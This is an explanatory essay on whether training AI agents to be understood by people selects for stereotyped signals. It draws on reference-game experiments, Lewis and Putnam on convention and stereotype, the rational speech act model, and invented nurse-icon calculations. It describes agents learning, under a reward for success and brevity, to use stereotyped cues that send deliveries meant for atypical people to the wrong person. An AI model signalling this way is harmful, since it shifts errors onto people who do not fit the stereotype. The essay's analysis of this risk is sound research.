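# Do AI agents rewarded for being understood by people learn stereotyped signals?

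## How two partners come to share a signal, and when the signal is a stereotype

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, increasingly work alongside people and have to communicate with them. Developers can train such an agent by having it send messages that a person acts on, and rewarding it when the person has understood what a message meant. The usual measure of this communicative success is the share of correct choices. But people tend to understand fastest what they already expect, and some of their expectations of one another are social stereotypes, generalized beliefs about a group that they apply to its members whether or not the beliefs are true of them. So a reward for being understood might teach an agent to use stereotyped signals.

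Suppose an agent in a hospital has to tell a new technician whom to give a repaired pump. A woman and a man in identical scrubs are standing at the desk. One is the nurse who needs the pump and the other is a surgeon, but the technician can't tell which is which. The agent could write "the nurse" or "the one with the green lanyard," and both would be accurate. "The nurse" is shorter, but a technician who assumes that nurses are women will take the pump to the woman, which is right only if she is the nurse. Used this way, "the nurse" is a stereotyped cue, a signal that identifies a person or role through a stereotype. The lanyard is an individuating cue, which identifies someone by a feature of their own, whatever group they belong to.

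### The reference game

Psychologists study this kind of problem with the reference game, in which a speaker describes or draws a target so that a listener can pick it out from several candidates. Krauss and Weinheimer showed in 1964 that partners shorten their descriptions when they meet the same targets repeatedly. A phrase about an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand might end up as "martini." *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) reports the best-known version of the game. Eight pairs of students took part, with a screen between the partners, who each had the same 12 tangrams, abstract silhouettes built from simple shapes. One student, the director, described the figures in order, and the other, the matcher, arranged a second set to match, for six rounds. Directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last. One director began with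 a person who is ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and finished with "the ice skater."

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs attribute the shortening to collaboration. The director offers a description, and the matcher accepts it or asks for more. Once both have accepted a description, they can rely on it next time. The partners settled 18 percent of figures with one simple offer and one acceptance in the first round, and 84 percent in the sixth.

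Their pairs made errors only 2 percent of the time, so the experiment shows falling effort but little about accuracy. Larger online versions show accuracy rising too. In *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019) analyzed 83 pairs, after dropping eight that seemed to be guessing or rushing. Partners typed to each other and learned after every choice whether it was right. Matchers chose wrongly on about a fifth of the first-round trials, but most pairs were close to perfect by the sixth round. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), with 151 pairs, also found that accuracy rose on repeated tangrams. Researchers now use AI models as speakers too, as in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025).

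Two findings from Hawkins and colleagues matter for the hospital case. First, different pairs settled on quite different labels and kept them. Second, the words most likely to survive to the last round were those that a director had used, at the start, for one target more than for the others, so feedback favored words that told the figures apart.

This is harder to apply to people at a desk, because the technician already has many expectations about nurses. Tangrams have no standard names, and *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) points out that two people shown the same silhouette will often describe it very differently. The partners start with few shared expectations about the targets and have to build a label almost from nothing.

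### Convention and prototype

"The ice skater" is a convention, which is a signal that keeps its meaning because each party expects the other to use it that way, though another signal could have served. The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as arguably still the received view in philosophy. Lewis starts from coordination problems. For example, two people want to meet and hardly care where, as long as they both go to the same place. Each therefore tries to go where the other will go.

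The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives Lewis's definition in full. A regularity in how a group behaves in a recurring situation is a convention when (1) everyone conforms to it, (2) everyone expects everyone else to conform, (3) everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions, (4) everyone prefers that all conform if at least all but one do, and (5) there is an incompatible regularity that everyone would prefer all to follow if at least all but one did. All of this must also be common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. The fifth condition makes conventions arbitrary, in the sense that driving on the right is a convention because driving on the left would also work.

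Lewis says that people who have no convention to follow often coordinate by salience, choosing the option that stands out. That option could even be uniquely bad, as long as everyone notices it and expects the others to notice it. After that, people follow precedent, because the option that worked last time now stands out for having worked. Stereotypes fit this description well. If the technician and the agent's designers all grew up with the idea that nurses are women, that idea can settle what a first message means even if nobody has judged it accurate, and each success gives a reason to repeat it.

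Some later philosophers treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree. According to the Stanford entry, Simons and Zollman think arbitrariness depends partly on how likely a solution is to emerge, and O'Connor measures it by that likelihood. On this view, a female figure standing for "nurse" is less arbitrary than "martini" standing for a tangram. Another signal could have worked, but people who share the stereotype would probably have chosen the female figure.

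People's expectations of a category often center on its prototypes, the members or images they treat as the "clearest cases, best examples of the category" (Rosch and Mervis, 1975). When Eleanor Rosch asked 200 American college students to rate how well various things exemplified furniture, chair and sofa ranked highest and telephone ranked sixtieth. People also confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that a less typical bird is one. A speaker who wants a fast, correct answer therefore has some reason to pick a prototypical image, whether the category is birds, furniture or people.

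### Three senses of "stereotyped"

A stereotype was originally a metal plate that printers cast from a mold of the type so that one page could run on several presses, as Merriam-Webster's *The Physical History of 'Stereotype'* explains. By the middle of the nineteenth century, people were using the word for anything repeated without change. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Stereotype' and other words from printers' lingo* gives an example from 1849, in which a husband complains of his wife's "stereotyped epithets of endearment." In 1922, the journalist Walter Lippmann seems to have popularized the word's use for preconceived ideas about groups of people.

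A "stereotyped" signal may be a fixed form, a typical example, or a generalization about a social group, and it can be any one of these without being the others. Once two partners have settled on "martini" for a tangram, the word is a fixed form, but the tangram doesn't look like a typical martini and no social group is involved. A quick sketch of a robin to mean "bird," drawn for the first time, uses a typical example but isn't a fixed form or a claim about people. If someone identifies the oldest person in an office as "whoever is losing to the printer," the phrase is new and fighting with a printer isn't a typical example of being old, but the description works only through a generalization about old people and machines.

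Evidence that agents settle into fixed or typical signals is therefore not enough to show that they have learned social stereotypes. The three are easy to confuse because they often coincide. For example, a staff app that always shows a female figure for "nurse" uses a fixed signal, depicts what many people would call a typical nurse, and draws on a generalization about women and men.

The philosophical use of "stereotype" also overlaps with the other senses. Hilary Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), used the word for the conventional idea of what a thing looks like, acts like or is. The University of Washington course handout *Putnam* gives the definition as a standardized description of features "typical or normal" for a kind. "Standardized" is close to the fixed-form sense, and "typical" is close to the prototype sense. When the kind is a group of people, the description is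 very nearly a social stereotype. Putnam acknowledged drawing on the everyday word, but he set malicious stereotypes aside.

Putnam claims that speakers need stereotypes. Someone who points at a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger has not acquired the word "tiger." To acquire it, a speaker must know that stereotypical tigers have stripes. The stereotype does not have to be correct, and not every tiger has to fit it, since an albino tiger is still a tiger. But for two people to talk about tigers, each must have the striped stereotype, know that the other has it, know that the other knows this, and so on, much as with Lewis's common knowledge.

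That last point also applies to the technician. A person can know the stereotype that nurses are women, think it a poor guide to any actual ward, and still use it to guess what a message means. Putnam thought that people could hardly communicate unless most of their stereotypes were fairly accurate, but any particular stereotype could still be wrong. His example is the New England stereotype, three centuries ago, of a witch as someone who made pacts with Satan and caused sickness. Sharing that stereotype helped people talk to one another about witches, but it didn't help them when they needed to be right about the world. An agent whose reward depends only on being understood is rewarded for communicating successfully, whether or not the stereotype it uses is accurate.

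### Weighing understanding against effort

The rational speech act model puts the choice of a message into mathematical form. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, trace the basic version to Frank and Goodman in 2012. In notation close to that of *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020), the speaker's rule is:

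P(u | m) ∝ exp( a [ log L(m | u) − c(u) ] )

Here m is the meaning the speaker wants to convey, such as which person to approach, and u is a message. P(u | m) is the probability that the speaker sends u to convey m. L(m | u) is the probability that the listener chooses m after receiving u. The logarithm of L(m | u) is zero when the listener is certain to choose m, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. The term c(u) is the effort the message takes, in words, strokes or time. The exponential, exp, turns each message's score into a positive number. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing each of these numbers by their sum over all available messages gives the probabilities.

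The remaining parameter, *a*, sets how strictly the speaker optimizes. When *a* is zero, the speaker picks at random among true messages (*Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals*, 2021). As *a* grows without limit, the speaker comes to send only the message with the best score.

Scontras and colleagues give the example of a speaker who has one word to pick out a blue circle from a set that also contains a blue square and a green square. "Blue" fits two of the objects, so L is 0.5, while "circle" fits only one, so L is 1. If the words have equal cost, the cost term cancels and each word's weight is L raised to the power a. When a is 1, the speaker says "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third.

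Stereotypes can enter the model through L. The simplest listener combines the literal meaning of a message with prior beliefs about what was likely before the message came. Modelers usually treat every candidate as equally likely beforehand, which leaves no stereotype in the model. But the technician cannot see who is a nurse, so the literal meaning of "the nurse" does not distinguish the woman from the man, and the technician chooses between them using prior beliefs about nurses.

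Suppose, using invented numbers, that "the nurse" sends the technician to the woman 90 percent of the time, that mentioning the lanyard always sends the technician to the right person, and that each word carries a penalty of 0.1. With a at 1, the agent writes "the nurse" 57 percent of the time when the woman is the nurse and 13 percent of the time when the man is. With a at 5, the figures are 81 percent and almost zero. So a strict speaker with an accurate estimate of its listener mostly avoids the mistake by using extra words for the man. But if the penalty exceeds about 0.58 per word, saving four words outweighs a tenfold drop in the chance of success. The agent then writes "the nurse" for the man more often than not, and the technician who reads it goes to the wrong person nine times in ten.

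The model has a second layer in which listeners also reason about speakers. With a at 1 and the value for words back at 0.1, a technician who reasons this way will notice that the agent would probably have mentioned the lanyard if it had meant the man. This raises the technician's confidence that "the nurse" means the woman from 90 percent to about 98. The short wording becomes an even worse way to point to a male nurse, although nobody's belief about nurses in general has changed.

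### Unfair to whom?

Fairness to the people described means that individuals who do not fit a stereotype are identified and portrayed as accurately as those who do. The male nurse is at a disadvantage if the technician hands the nurse's pump to the surgeon. It is harder to say whether he is also at a disadvantage when the agent identifies him correctly but always needs a longer description, and a count of correct choices would not show the extra length.

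Fairness to listeners means that people from different groups understand the agent equally well. A technician from a place where most nurses are men would take "the nurse" to mean the man, and an agent tuned to the majority's reading would keep sending that technician to the wrong person. Putnam observed that what speakers must know about a word depends heavily on their culture.

A signal that avoids stereotypes can still be unclear to some listeners. *From partners to populations* (2021) notes that the short labels at the end of a reference game are often incomprehensible to overhearers who missed the beginning. These labels are conventions that two partners have built up over their shared history. If the agent and one technician come to call the male nurse "lanyard," he gets his pump, but the technician on the next shift won't know who "lanyard" is.

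One position is that rewarding agents for being understood selects for stereotypes, because a stereotype takes little effort to produce and most listeners can already read it. The other is that rewarding success alone favors any signal that leads the particular listener to the right target, so any advantage for stereotyped signals must come from something else, such as pressure to be brief or human raters' liking for the familiar.

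## The case that rewarding understanding selects stereotypes

The argument that a reward for understanding favors stereotypes has four premises:

1. Listeners work out what a message means by drawing on their own associations.
2. Some of those associations are social stereotypes.
3. A cue that draws on a stereotype can be short, and listeners read it quickly.
4. Training makes an agent more likely to send whatever succeeds at low cost.

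If all four are true, training will tend to make an agent's signals more stereotyped. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if the developers never mention women, men or nurses in the reward, because the listeners already hold the stereotype.

### What listeners bring to a message

People use stereotypes to interpret a sentence before they have heard all of it. In *Ladies First*, Guerra, Bernotat and colleagues (2021) tracked the eyes of 51 German speakers who looked at a picture of a woman and a man with the same occupation while listening to a sentence. The sentence gave an action first and the person last, as in "The wood is being painted by the florist," and the German word for "florist" showed whether it was the woman or the man. When the action was one that people associate with women, such as painting, listeners favored the woman 1.2 seconds before the sentence named anyone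 if the picture showed two florists, and 0.8 seconds before if it showed two soldiers. When the verb was neutral, such as "stored," they waited for the noun.

Listeners can look at someone without choosing them, and the effect was uneven. An action associated with men drew listeners' eyes to the man only when the picture showed an occupation associated with women, which the researchers had not predicted. Still, listeners used the stereotype even though it was no help in this experiment, where a given sentence ended with the same person whichever verb came before.

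How strongly they did so had no detectable relation to their answers on questionnaires about sexism and gender roles. A much older study suggests why. Devine (1989), in *Stereotypes and Prejudice*, asked 40 white American students to write down the cultural stereotype of Black people, whether or not they believed it. Students who scored high and low on a prejudice scale listed much the same things, and two judges couldn't reliably tell from the lists which group a student belonged to. With about 20 students in each group, the study could have missed modest differences. But it fits the earlier point that a stereotyped cue works as long as listeners know the stereotype, even if they don't believe it.

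*Gender stereotypes across the ages* (Siyanova-Chanturia, Warren and colleagues, 2015) gives direct evidence on speed from 126 Italians, ranging from third-graders to people in their seventies and eighties. Each person heard a role, such as "headmaster," then a family term, such as "father" or "mother," and decided whether the two could describe the same person. At every age, people said yes faster when the pair fit the stereotype. The young adults accepted between 84 and 92 percent of the mismatched pairs, so they mostly knew that the person running a school could be someone's mother, but they took longer to say so. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which people were faster with matching pairs even after being explicitly told to suppress their stereotypes.

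Reading experiments also suggest that language can be easier to process when it matches gender stereotypes. *Role descriptions induce gender mismatch effects in eye movements during reading* (Reali, Esaulova and colleagues, 2015) found that English readers had more trouble with "he" or "she" when the pronoun clashed with the usual gender of an occupation. For strongly gender-typed occupations such as blacksmith and beautician, eye movements also correlated with people's ratings of how typical the occupation was for each gender. In Russian, a noun for a profession can take a masculine adjective and a feminine verb when the person is a woman. *Gender stereotypes in agreement processing with role nouns* (2025) found that, for stereotypically male professions, readers took longer over these grammatical sentences than over ungrammatical ones with a feminine adjective and a masculine verb.

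So a stereotype speeds up understanding when it fits the case and slows it down when it doesn't. The third premise also covers how long a message has to be, which these experiments don't measure. That part rests on the simpler argument that a speaker can leave out whatever the listener will assume anyway.

Psychologists have also argued that stereotypes save mental effort. In *Stereotypes as energy-saving devices*, Macrae, Milne and Bodenhausen (1994) had people form impressions of strangers while following a passage of prose. People who saw a stereotype label for each stranger did better on the passage, as if the label had freed up attention. The effect also appeared when the researchers flashed the labels too briefly for people to notice them, and when they measured spare attention with a reaction-time task. However, Henesy (2021), in *Do Stereotypes Simplify Cognitive Processing?*, repeated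 the first of these studies with similar materials and found no such benefit. One undergraduate thesis doesn't settle the matter, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the 1994 result. The argument doesn't depend on that result, because a stereotyped cue can be selected if listeners read it quickly and correctly, even if it doesn't free up their attention.

### The nurse icon

*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* shows one way the fourth premise, which is about training, can be true. The researchers had a speaker model produce four descriptions of a target image, and a listener model guessed the target from each one. They then trained the speaker to prefer the shortest description that had led to a correct guess over any that were longer or had failed. In games with people, the trained speaker's messages became up to 41 percent shorter as the game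 went on, while its success rose. When the researchers trained a speaker on success alone, its messages grew 7 percent longer over a game. The targets were photographs and tangrams, and the experiments did not test for social stereotypes, but the method would reward a stereotyped description if it were the shortest one that worked.

Here is an invented example of how that could happen. A hospital agent sends a technician an icon that means "take this to the nurse," and the agent must use the same icon for every delivery. It can choose between two. A female figure costs 1 stroke. The technician reads it correctly 92 percent of the time when the nurse is a woman and 22 percent of the time when the nurse is a man. A picture of a tool that nurses carry costs 3 strokes, and the technician reads it correctly 95 percent of the time for everyone. Ten percent of the nurses are men, so the average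 success of the female figure is

0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.85

Suppose the developers score each icon by its success minus *k* times its strokes. The number *k* is how much success they are willing to give up to save one stroke. The female figure scores 0.85 − *k* and the tool scores 0.95 − 3*k*. The female figure therefore wins when

0.85 − *k* > 0.95 − 3*k*, which means *k* > 0.05

At *k* = 0.06, for example, the female figure scores 0.79 and the tool 0.77. An agent that learned to maximize this score would settle on the female figure, even though the technician misreads it three times as often.

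The average of 0.85 hides the men's 22 percent chance of getting a delivery. Out of 100 deliveries, about 15 go wrong, roughly 7 of them meant for the 90 women and 8 for the 10 men, so the men are a tenth of the nurses but suffer just over half of the errors. The average also rises as men become rarer. If only one nurse in 50 were a man, it would be about 0.91 and the female figure would win at any *k* above 0.022, though each man's chance of getting a delivery would still be 22 percent.

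A developer could also use the method from the image experiments, which has no *k*. That method favors a shorter message over a longer one whenever the listener understands both, however small the difference in length. If the agent tried both icons on every delivery, training would favor the female figure in 85 percent of cases. It would favor the tool in about 14 percent, when the figure failed and the tool worked, assuming the two icons fail independently. This would push an agent that can't tell which nurse is on duty strongly toward the female figure.

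### The belief counts, whether or not it is true

The reward in this example depends on what the technician does, which depends on what the technician believes. Even a true generalization therefore helps the agent only if its listeners believe it. If technicians did not tend to connect women with nursing, the female figure would be a poor signal even in a hospital where every nurse was a woman, and it might well send them to the women's restroom.

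A false stereotype can be very useful for making oneself understood. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) mentions the stereotype that the Irish have red hair, which is true of only about 10 percent of them. If an agent had to label the tables at an international conference without using words or flags, it might put a red-haired figure on the Irish table. Most people would probably find the right table even if every Irish delegate had brown hair, because they only need to know the stereotype to work out which country the agent means.

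The facts matter more with the nurse icon because the technician has to find a particular person, and the facts determine how often the stereotype leads to a mistake. If half of the nurses were men and the technicians' beliefs stayed the same, the average success of the female figure would drop to 0.57, and it would win only if *k* were above 0.19. So the facts can lower the reward for a stereotyped signal, but only through failed deliveries. Where failures are rare, or where a false belief causes none, training does little or nothing to move agents away from the stereotype.

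### Why small differences become strong signals

Stereotypes are often partly true. *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports research in which people guessed correctly about 85 percent of the time whether men or women were higher on a trait. But someone can be right about the direction of a difference and badly wrong about its size, and Bordalo and colleagues model how this can happen.

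They start from the representativeness heuristic, an idea of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Roughly, when people think about a group, what comes to mind first is whatever sets it apart from other groups, which may not be what is most common in it. Bordalo and colleagues measure how representative a type *t* is of a group *G*, compared with another group −*G*, by the ratio

R = Pr(t | G) / Pr(t | −G)

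The top of the fraction is the share of the group that belongs to the type, and the bottom is the share of the comparison group that does. In the model, people overestimate types with high ratios. One version of the rule is

believed share of t ∝ Pr(t | G) × R^θ

where θ sets the strength of the distortion. When θ is zero, people's beliefs are accurate.

Bordalo and colleagues' main example is the belief that people in Florida are old. They give the population figures below, which come from the 2010 census. The last column applies their rule with θ = 2, a value chosen only for illustration.

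| Age | Florida | United States | Ratio | Believed share in Florida |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 24.0% | 26.9% | 0.89 | 18% |
| 20–44 | 31.7% | 33.6% | 0.94 | 27% |
| 45–64 | 27.0% | 26.4% | 1.02 | 27% |
| 65 and over | 17.4% | 13.1% | 1.33 | 29% |

People over 65 are the smallest of the four age groups in Florida, and their share is only about four points higher than in the country as a whole. But they have the highest ratio of Florida share to national share, and with this amount of distortion people judge them to be the largest group. More generally, Bordalo and colleagues prove that if two groups have the same ranking of types from most to least common, the most representative type of at least one group is not its most common type. Stereotypes can therefore be least accurate when two groups are very similar.

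Bordalo and colleagues' ratio also matters for choosing a signal, although they don't study communication. Suppose someone has to guess whether a picture stands for Florida or for the whole country, and thinks both equally likely at first. If the picture shows a typical resident, and that resident is over 65, the odds in favor of Florida should be multiplied by this ratio, to 1.33 to 1. An agent that has to communicate "Florida" therefore has a reason to draw an old person rather than a middle-aged one, even though Florida has more middle-aged people.

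This would be a weak signal if listeners had accurate beliefs. A listener who picked each answer as often as they thought it likely to be right would then pick Florida 57 percent of the time. If the same listener thought that 29 percent of Floridians were over 65, but had the right figure for the country, they would pick Florida 69 percent of the time. The exaggeration makes the signal work better, so an agent that learns from its successes would be rewarded more often for using it.

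The evidence for the model comes partly from an experiment with cartoon children in colored T-shirts. Bordalo and colleagues showed 301 people a group of 25 girls next to a group of 25 boys for 15 seconds. In one version, 13 girls wore purple and 12 wore green. Some people saw boys with the same mix of colors, while others saw 13 boys in purple and 12 in blue, so only girls wore green. When the less common color appeared in both groups, 35 percent of people wrongly thought it was the most common, compared with 46 percent when it appeared in only one group.

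This effect is modest, and it varied across the team's other experiments, appearing in five of six samples with designs like this one but in only three of five where the types had a natural order. The team's data on political beliefs show exaggeration more consistently. The team compared Americans' beliefs about typical liberals and conservatives with the two groups' actual positions, using two sets of surveys. People overestimated the gap in 109 of the 111 observations, on average by 0.62 points on six- or seven-point scales.

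A later paper, *Memory and Representativeness* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2021), traces the heuristic to how memory works. When people think of a group, they recall examples of its members, but types that are also common in other groups are harder to recall because memories of those groups interfere. On this account, people thinking of Florida recall retirees more easily than 30-year-olds, because 30-year-olds are common everywhere.

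Bordalo and colleagues note that many studies have found beliefs about race and gender to be roughly accurate, while others have found that people overestimate or underestimate the real differences. The argument about training doesn't require stereotypes to exaggerate these differences, since the technicians in the nurse example could know exactly what share of nurses are women and still take most of the men's deliveries to the wrong person. The model adds a reason to expect that stereotyped signals will sometimes work much better than the facts would justify.

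### What the argument needs

The argument works only under certain conditions. The first is that listeners share the stereotype. In the nurse icon example, suppose a fifth of the technicians don't associate nursing with either gender and find the right person only half the time when they see the female figure. The figure's average success then falls from 0.85 to 0.78. At *k* = 0.06 it scores 0.72, less than the tool, which still scores 0.77.

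Length must also count against a message. If *k* is zero, the tool wins by 0.95 to 0.85. The reward doesn't need an explicit length penalty, because a small screen or an impatient user could also make longer messages less likely to earn it.

The case for stereotyped signals also depends on the agent having no simple individuating cue it could send instead. If the agent could send a single dot in the color of the nurse's lanyard, and technicians read it correctly 95 percent of the time, the dot would beat the female figure at every value of *k*. A simpler drawing of the tool, with 2 strokes instead of 3, would double the threshold for *k* from 0.05 to 0.10.

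Finally, the reward has to average over cases so that many easy successes can make up for a few people's failures. If the developers gave women and men equal weight, the female figure would win only with *k* above 0.19. If they scored each icon by how well it worked for the group it served worst, *k* would have to be above 0.365 for the female figure to win.

The example also assumes that the agent uses one icon for everybody. An agent that knew who was on duty could draw the female figure for women and the tool for men. It would succeed 92 percent of the time with an average of 1.2 strokes, and at *k* = 0.06 it would score 0.85, which is better than either icon alone. The men would get their deliveries, but their sign would take more strokes than the women's, much as people who say "nurse" for a woman often say "male nurse" for a man.

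## The case that success alone does not favor stereotypes

In the nurse icon example, the female figure does better than the tool only if strokes are penalized. The messages about the pump work the same way. If words carry no penalty and *a*, the strictness of the speaker, is 5, the agent mentions the lanyard 63 percent of the time when the woman is the nurse, and almost always when the man is. As *a* grows, the agent stops writing "the nurse", because those words identify the woman only 90 percent of the time, while mentioning the lanyard always identifies her.

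A reward for success alone gives an agent no reason to prefer a stereotype to a clearer signal. If technicians always took "the nurse" to mean the woman, that message and the one mentioning the lanyard would work equally well when she was the nurse, but the lanyard message would work better when the man was. Research on how people describe things and adapt to their partners also supports this view. A separate argument holds that the stereotypes in AI output come from training data rather than from the reward.

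### Speakers mention what is unusual

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975 that cooperative speakers give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. A speaker who follows this rule has to mention whatever the listener would otherwise get wrong. An agent that learned to do the same would take the most care when describing people who don't fit a stereotype.

People do seem to describe objects this way. In *When redundancy is useful*, Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019) had 61 pairs play an online reference game with pictures of food. Each display showed three items, and the foods came in typical, less typical and very odd colors, such as yellow, brown and blue bananas. Other people rated how well each item fit its name on a scale from 0 to 1, giving the yellow banana 0.98 and the blue one 0.42. Speakers named the color less often when the item fit its name better. The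 estimated effect implies that the odds of naming the color were about ten times higher for the blue banana than for the yellow one.

Speakers often named an odd color even when the display contained only one banana and "banana" would have been enough. Degen and colleagues argue that the color word, which looks like wasted effort under Grice's rule, helps the listener because "banana" is a poor description of something blue. In the standard rational speech act model, a word is either true or false of each object. They adapt the model so that a word can fit some objects better than others. In their illustration, which uses made-up values for how well the words fit, the speaker says just "banana" 95 percent of the time for a yellow banana, 29 percent for a brown one and 4 percent for a blue one.

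Everyday speech shows a similar pattern. Bergey, Morris and Yurovsky (2020), in *Children hear more about what is atypical than what is typical*, used recordings of 64 Chicago-area children at home with their parents, made between the ages of 14 and 58 months. They took 1,901 adjective-noun pairs from the parents' speech and asked people to rate how often each adjective was true of its noun, on a seven-point scale from "never" to "always." The average rating was about three quarters of a point below the midpoint, "about half the time," so parents mostly used adjectives for features that things don't usually have. This tendency was weaker but still present when they spoke to the youngest children. A follow-up with nearly 5,000 pairs, *Language selectively encodes atypical features of the world*, found the same tendency when adults talk to each other.

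Most of this evidence concerns things like carrots and shoes, but people also flag the unexpected when they talk about one another. *How Stereotypes Are Shared Through Language*, a review by Beukeboom and Burgers (2019), reports that people tend to mention someone's sex when it doesn't fit the stereotype of the job, as in "female surgeon" and "male nurse," and to leave it out when it does. The review also describes studies in which people passing on information about others dwell on what fits the stereotype, so being informative is not the only thing that shapes how people describe each other.

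But "male nurse" only helps someone who would otherwise picture a woman. The label gets the pump to the right person by correcting the stereotype in this one case, while "nurse" on its own still means a woman. Beukeboom and Burgers argue that such labels help preserve stereotypes by putting exceptions in a separate category, which leaves the general belief intact. A technician who had never thought of nursing as women's work might also start to wonder why the agent keeps mentioning that a nurse is a man.

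It is less clear what listeners learn from hearing many such labels. Bergey and colleagues point out that children who rely on language to learn about something, such as an unfamiliar social group, could think its unusual features are more common than they are. A child who kept hearing about male nurses might overestimate how many there are. Either way, the agent could avoid the problem by mentioning the lanyard, as long as it did so for women as well as men.

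The food experiment also suggests a risk in how typical cases are described. Speakers sometimes called a yellow banana just "the banana" even when the display held another banana, presumably trusting the listener to pick the most typical one. They always named the color of a blue banana in such displays. If an agent did the same with a woman and a man who were both nurses, "the nurse" would mean the woman, and only the man would need a longer description.

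### Two partners can leave a stereotype behind

A stereotype matters most when a listener knows nothing else about how the speaker uses a signal. Partners who communicate repeatedly learn what each other's signals mean, and this can override their initial expectations. *From partners to populations* models this process mathematically, with people holding beliefs at two levels.

At the upper level is an expectation about the whole community, written Θ, which covers both what most people mean by a word and how much they vary. A doctor can expect nearly every patient to understand "dog" but far fewer to understand "sclerotic aorta." This expectation supplies the first guess about any particular partner. The guess about what words mean to partner *k* is written φ_k. After each exchange, both partners see which target the speaker had in mind and which one the listener chose, and they revise their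 guesses about each other. If D_k is the record of exchanges with partner *k*, the rule for revising is

P(φ_k, Θ | D_k) ∝ P(D_k | φ_k) × P(φ_k | Θ) × P(Θ)

The last term is the belief about the community before these exchanges. The middle term is how likely partner *k*'s meanings are in such a community, and the first is how well those meanings explain what happened. Because the rule revises φ_k and Θ together, experience with one partner also changes what a person expects of strangers. The change is small because the partner might be unusual.

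A much simpler calculation illustrates this. Suppose an agent uses a female figure to mean "surgeon," because the surgeon on its ward is a woman. A new technician expects the figure to mean "nurse," as strongly as if eight of ten earlier signs had meant that, and so assigns the stereotyped reading a probability of 8/10, or 0.8. Each delivery for the surgeon counts as one more observation against that reading. After six of these the probability is 8/16, or one half, and after seven it is 8/17, or about 0.47. From then on, a technician who goes with the likelier reading will take the delivery to the surgeon.

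Now the technician moves to a ward with a different agent. The technician would start at 0.8 if nothing carried over between partners, and at 0.47 if every past delivery counted equally, whoever sent it. The model's prediction lies in between. Treating the whole first agent as a single observation about agents in general gives a rough estimate of 8/11, or about 0.73. By that estimate, the technician would have to meet seven agents that used the figure for "surgeon" before expecting the next one to do so.

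The researchers tested the model on 92 people in 23 groups of four. Each person played a reference game with the other three in turn, typing descriptions of the same four tangrams for 16 trials per partner. Messages got shorter over the trials with each partner and longer again when a new partner arrived, as if people did not expect a stranger to know the labels they had just developed. But people's first message to each new partner was shorter than their first message to the previous one. Group members who weren't currently playing together also came to use more of the same words. The researchers compared three versions of the model, and only the one with two levels predicted all of these results. They acknowledge that practice could explain some of the shortening, but practice alone wouldn't explain why each group converged on its own labels.

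In a further experiment, 127 pairs used invented words to refer to shapes. Some pairs always had to tell apart very similar shapes, such as two blue squares, while others never did. The pairs developed vocabularies that reflected the distinctions they needed. This matters for stereotypes because a signal for a group is useless for telling its members apart. If all six nurses on a ward are women, the technician can't work out from a female figure which of them needs the pump, so an agent rewarded for successful deliveries would have to signal something else about her.

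But partners need time to build these conventions. In the surgeon example, a technician who always follows the likelier reading gets the first six deliveries wrong, has an even chance on the seventh, and gets the rest right. The agent would succeed about 94 percent of the time over 100 deliveries, but only 35 percent over 10.

A new sign that fits no stereotype is easier to teach. Suppose the agent uses a blue triangle for "nurse" and the technician doesn't know whether it means the nurse or the surgeon. The technician guesses once, learns the answer and is right from then on. A female figure that meant "nurse" would have worked the first time. The stereotype therefore prevents an average of half a failed delivery per partner. That matters little to two partners who will work together for a year, but a lot to a visitor who uses a hospital's information screen once.

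Even if one partner learns the new meaning well, the agent's next partner still starts from the old expectation. An agent that keeps no record of who it is talking to can't adapt to individual people. In training, it would learn whatever works for most people at a first meeting, which could well be a stereotype.

The number of exchanges needed, seven in this case, also depends on how firmly the technician holds the stereotype. With a strength of 80 to 20, the belief still starts at 0.8 but takes 61 contrary exchanges to fall below one half. Forgetting also makes the belief harder to change. In some of the simulations in *From partners to populations*, each exchange counts for only 80 percent as much as the one after it. If the technician in the simple example forgot at that rate, all the contrary exchanges together would never count for more than five recent ones. The belief would level off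 at 8/15, or about 0.53, so the technician would keep going to the nurse.

Even a private convention may depend heavily on associations people already have. Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, showed outsiders the messages from earlier reference games and asked them to pick the target from 12 tangrams. In one experiment, 60 outsiders chose correctly 62 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent expected from guessing. They did only somewhat worse with messages from the last round than with those from the first. Descriptions that resembled those from other games were also much easier to understand. So the labels partners settle on usually made some sense to begin with. When the targets are people, a stereotype could be the reason a label made sense at first.

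### Data or reward

An agent might also use stereotypes because it learned them before anyone rewarded it for being understood. Developers usually begin by training a language model to predict text, and that text contains many stereotypes. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) tested whether BERT, a model trained mainly to fill in missing words, could predict the gender of people in various professions. BERT was right about 83 percent of the time when the person's gender fit the stereotype of the profession and 44 percent when it didn't, which is worse than guessing. For men, the figures were 93 and 40 percent. Nobody had rewarded BERT for being understood, so its stereotypes must have another source, most likely its training text.

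This may seem odd if people mostly mention what is unusual. *Language selectively encodes atypical features of the world* found that BERT was poor at learning from text which adjectives are typical of which nouns, though the larger model GPT-3 succeeded. Writers can leave out the color of a carrot, but in English they can't easily keep referring to a nurse without writing "he" or "she." This is probably why the typical gender gets into the text even when nobody thinks it worth mentioning.

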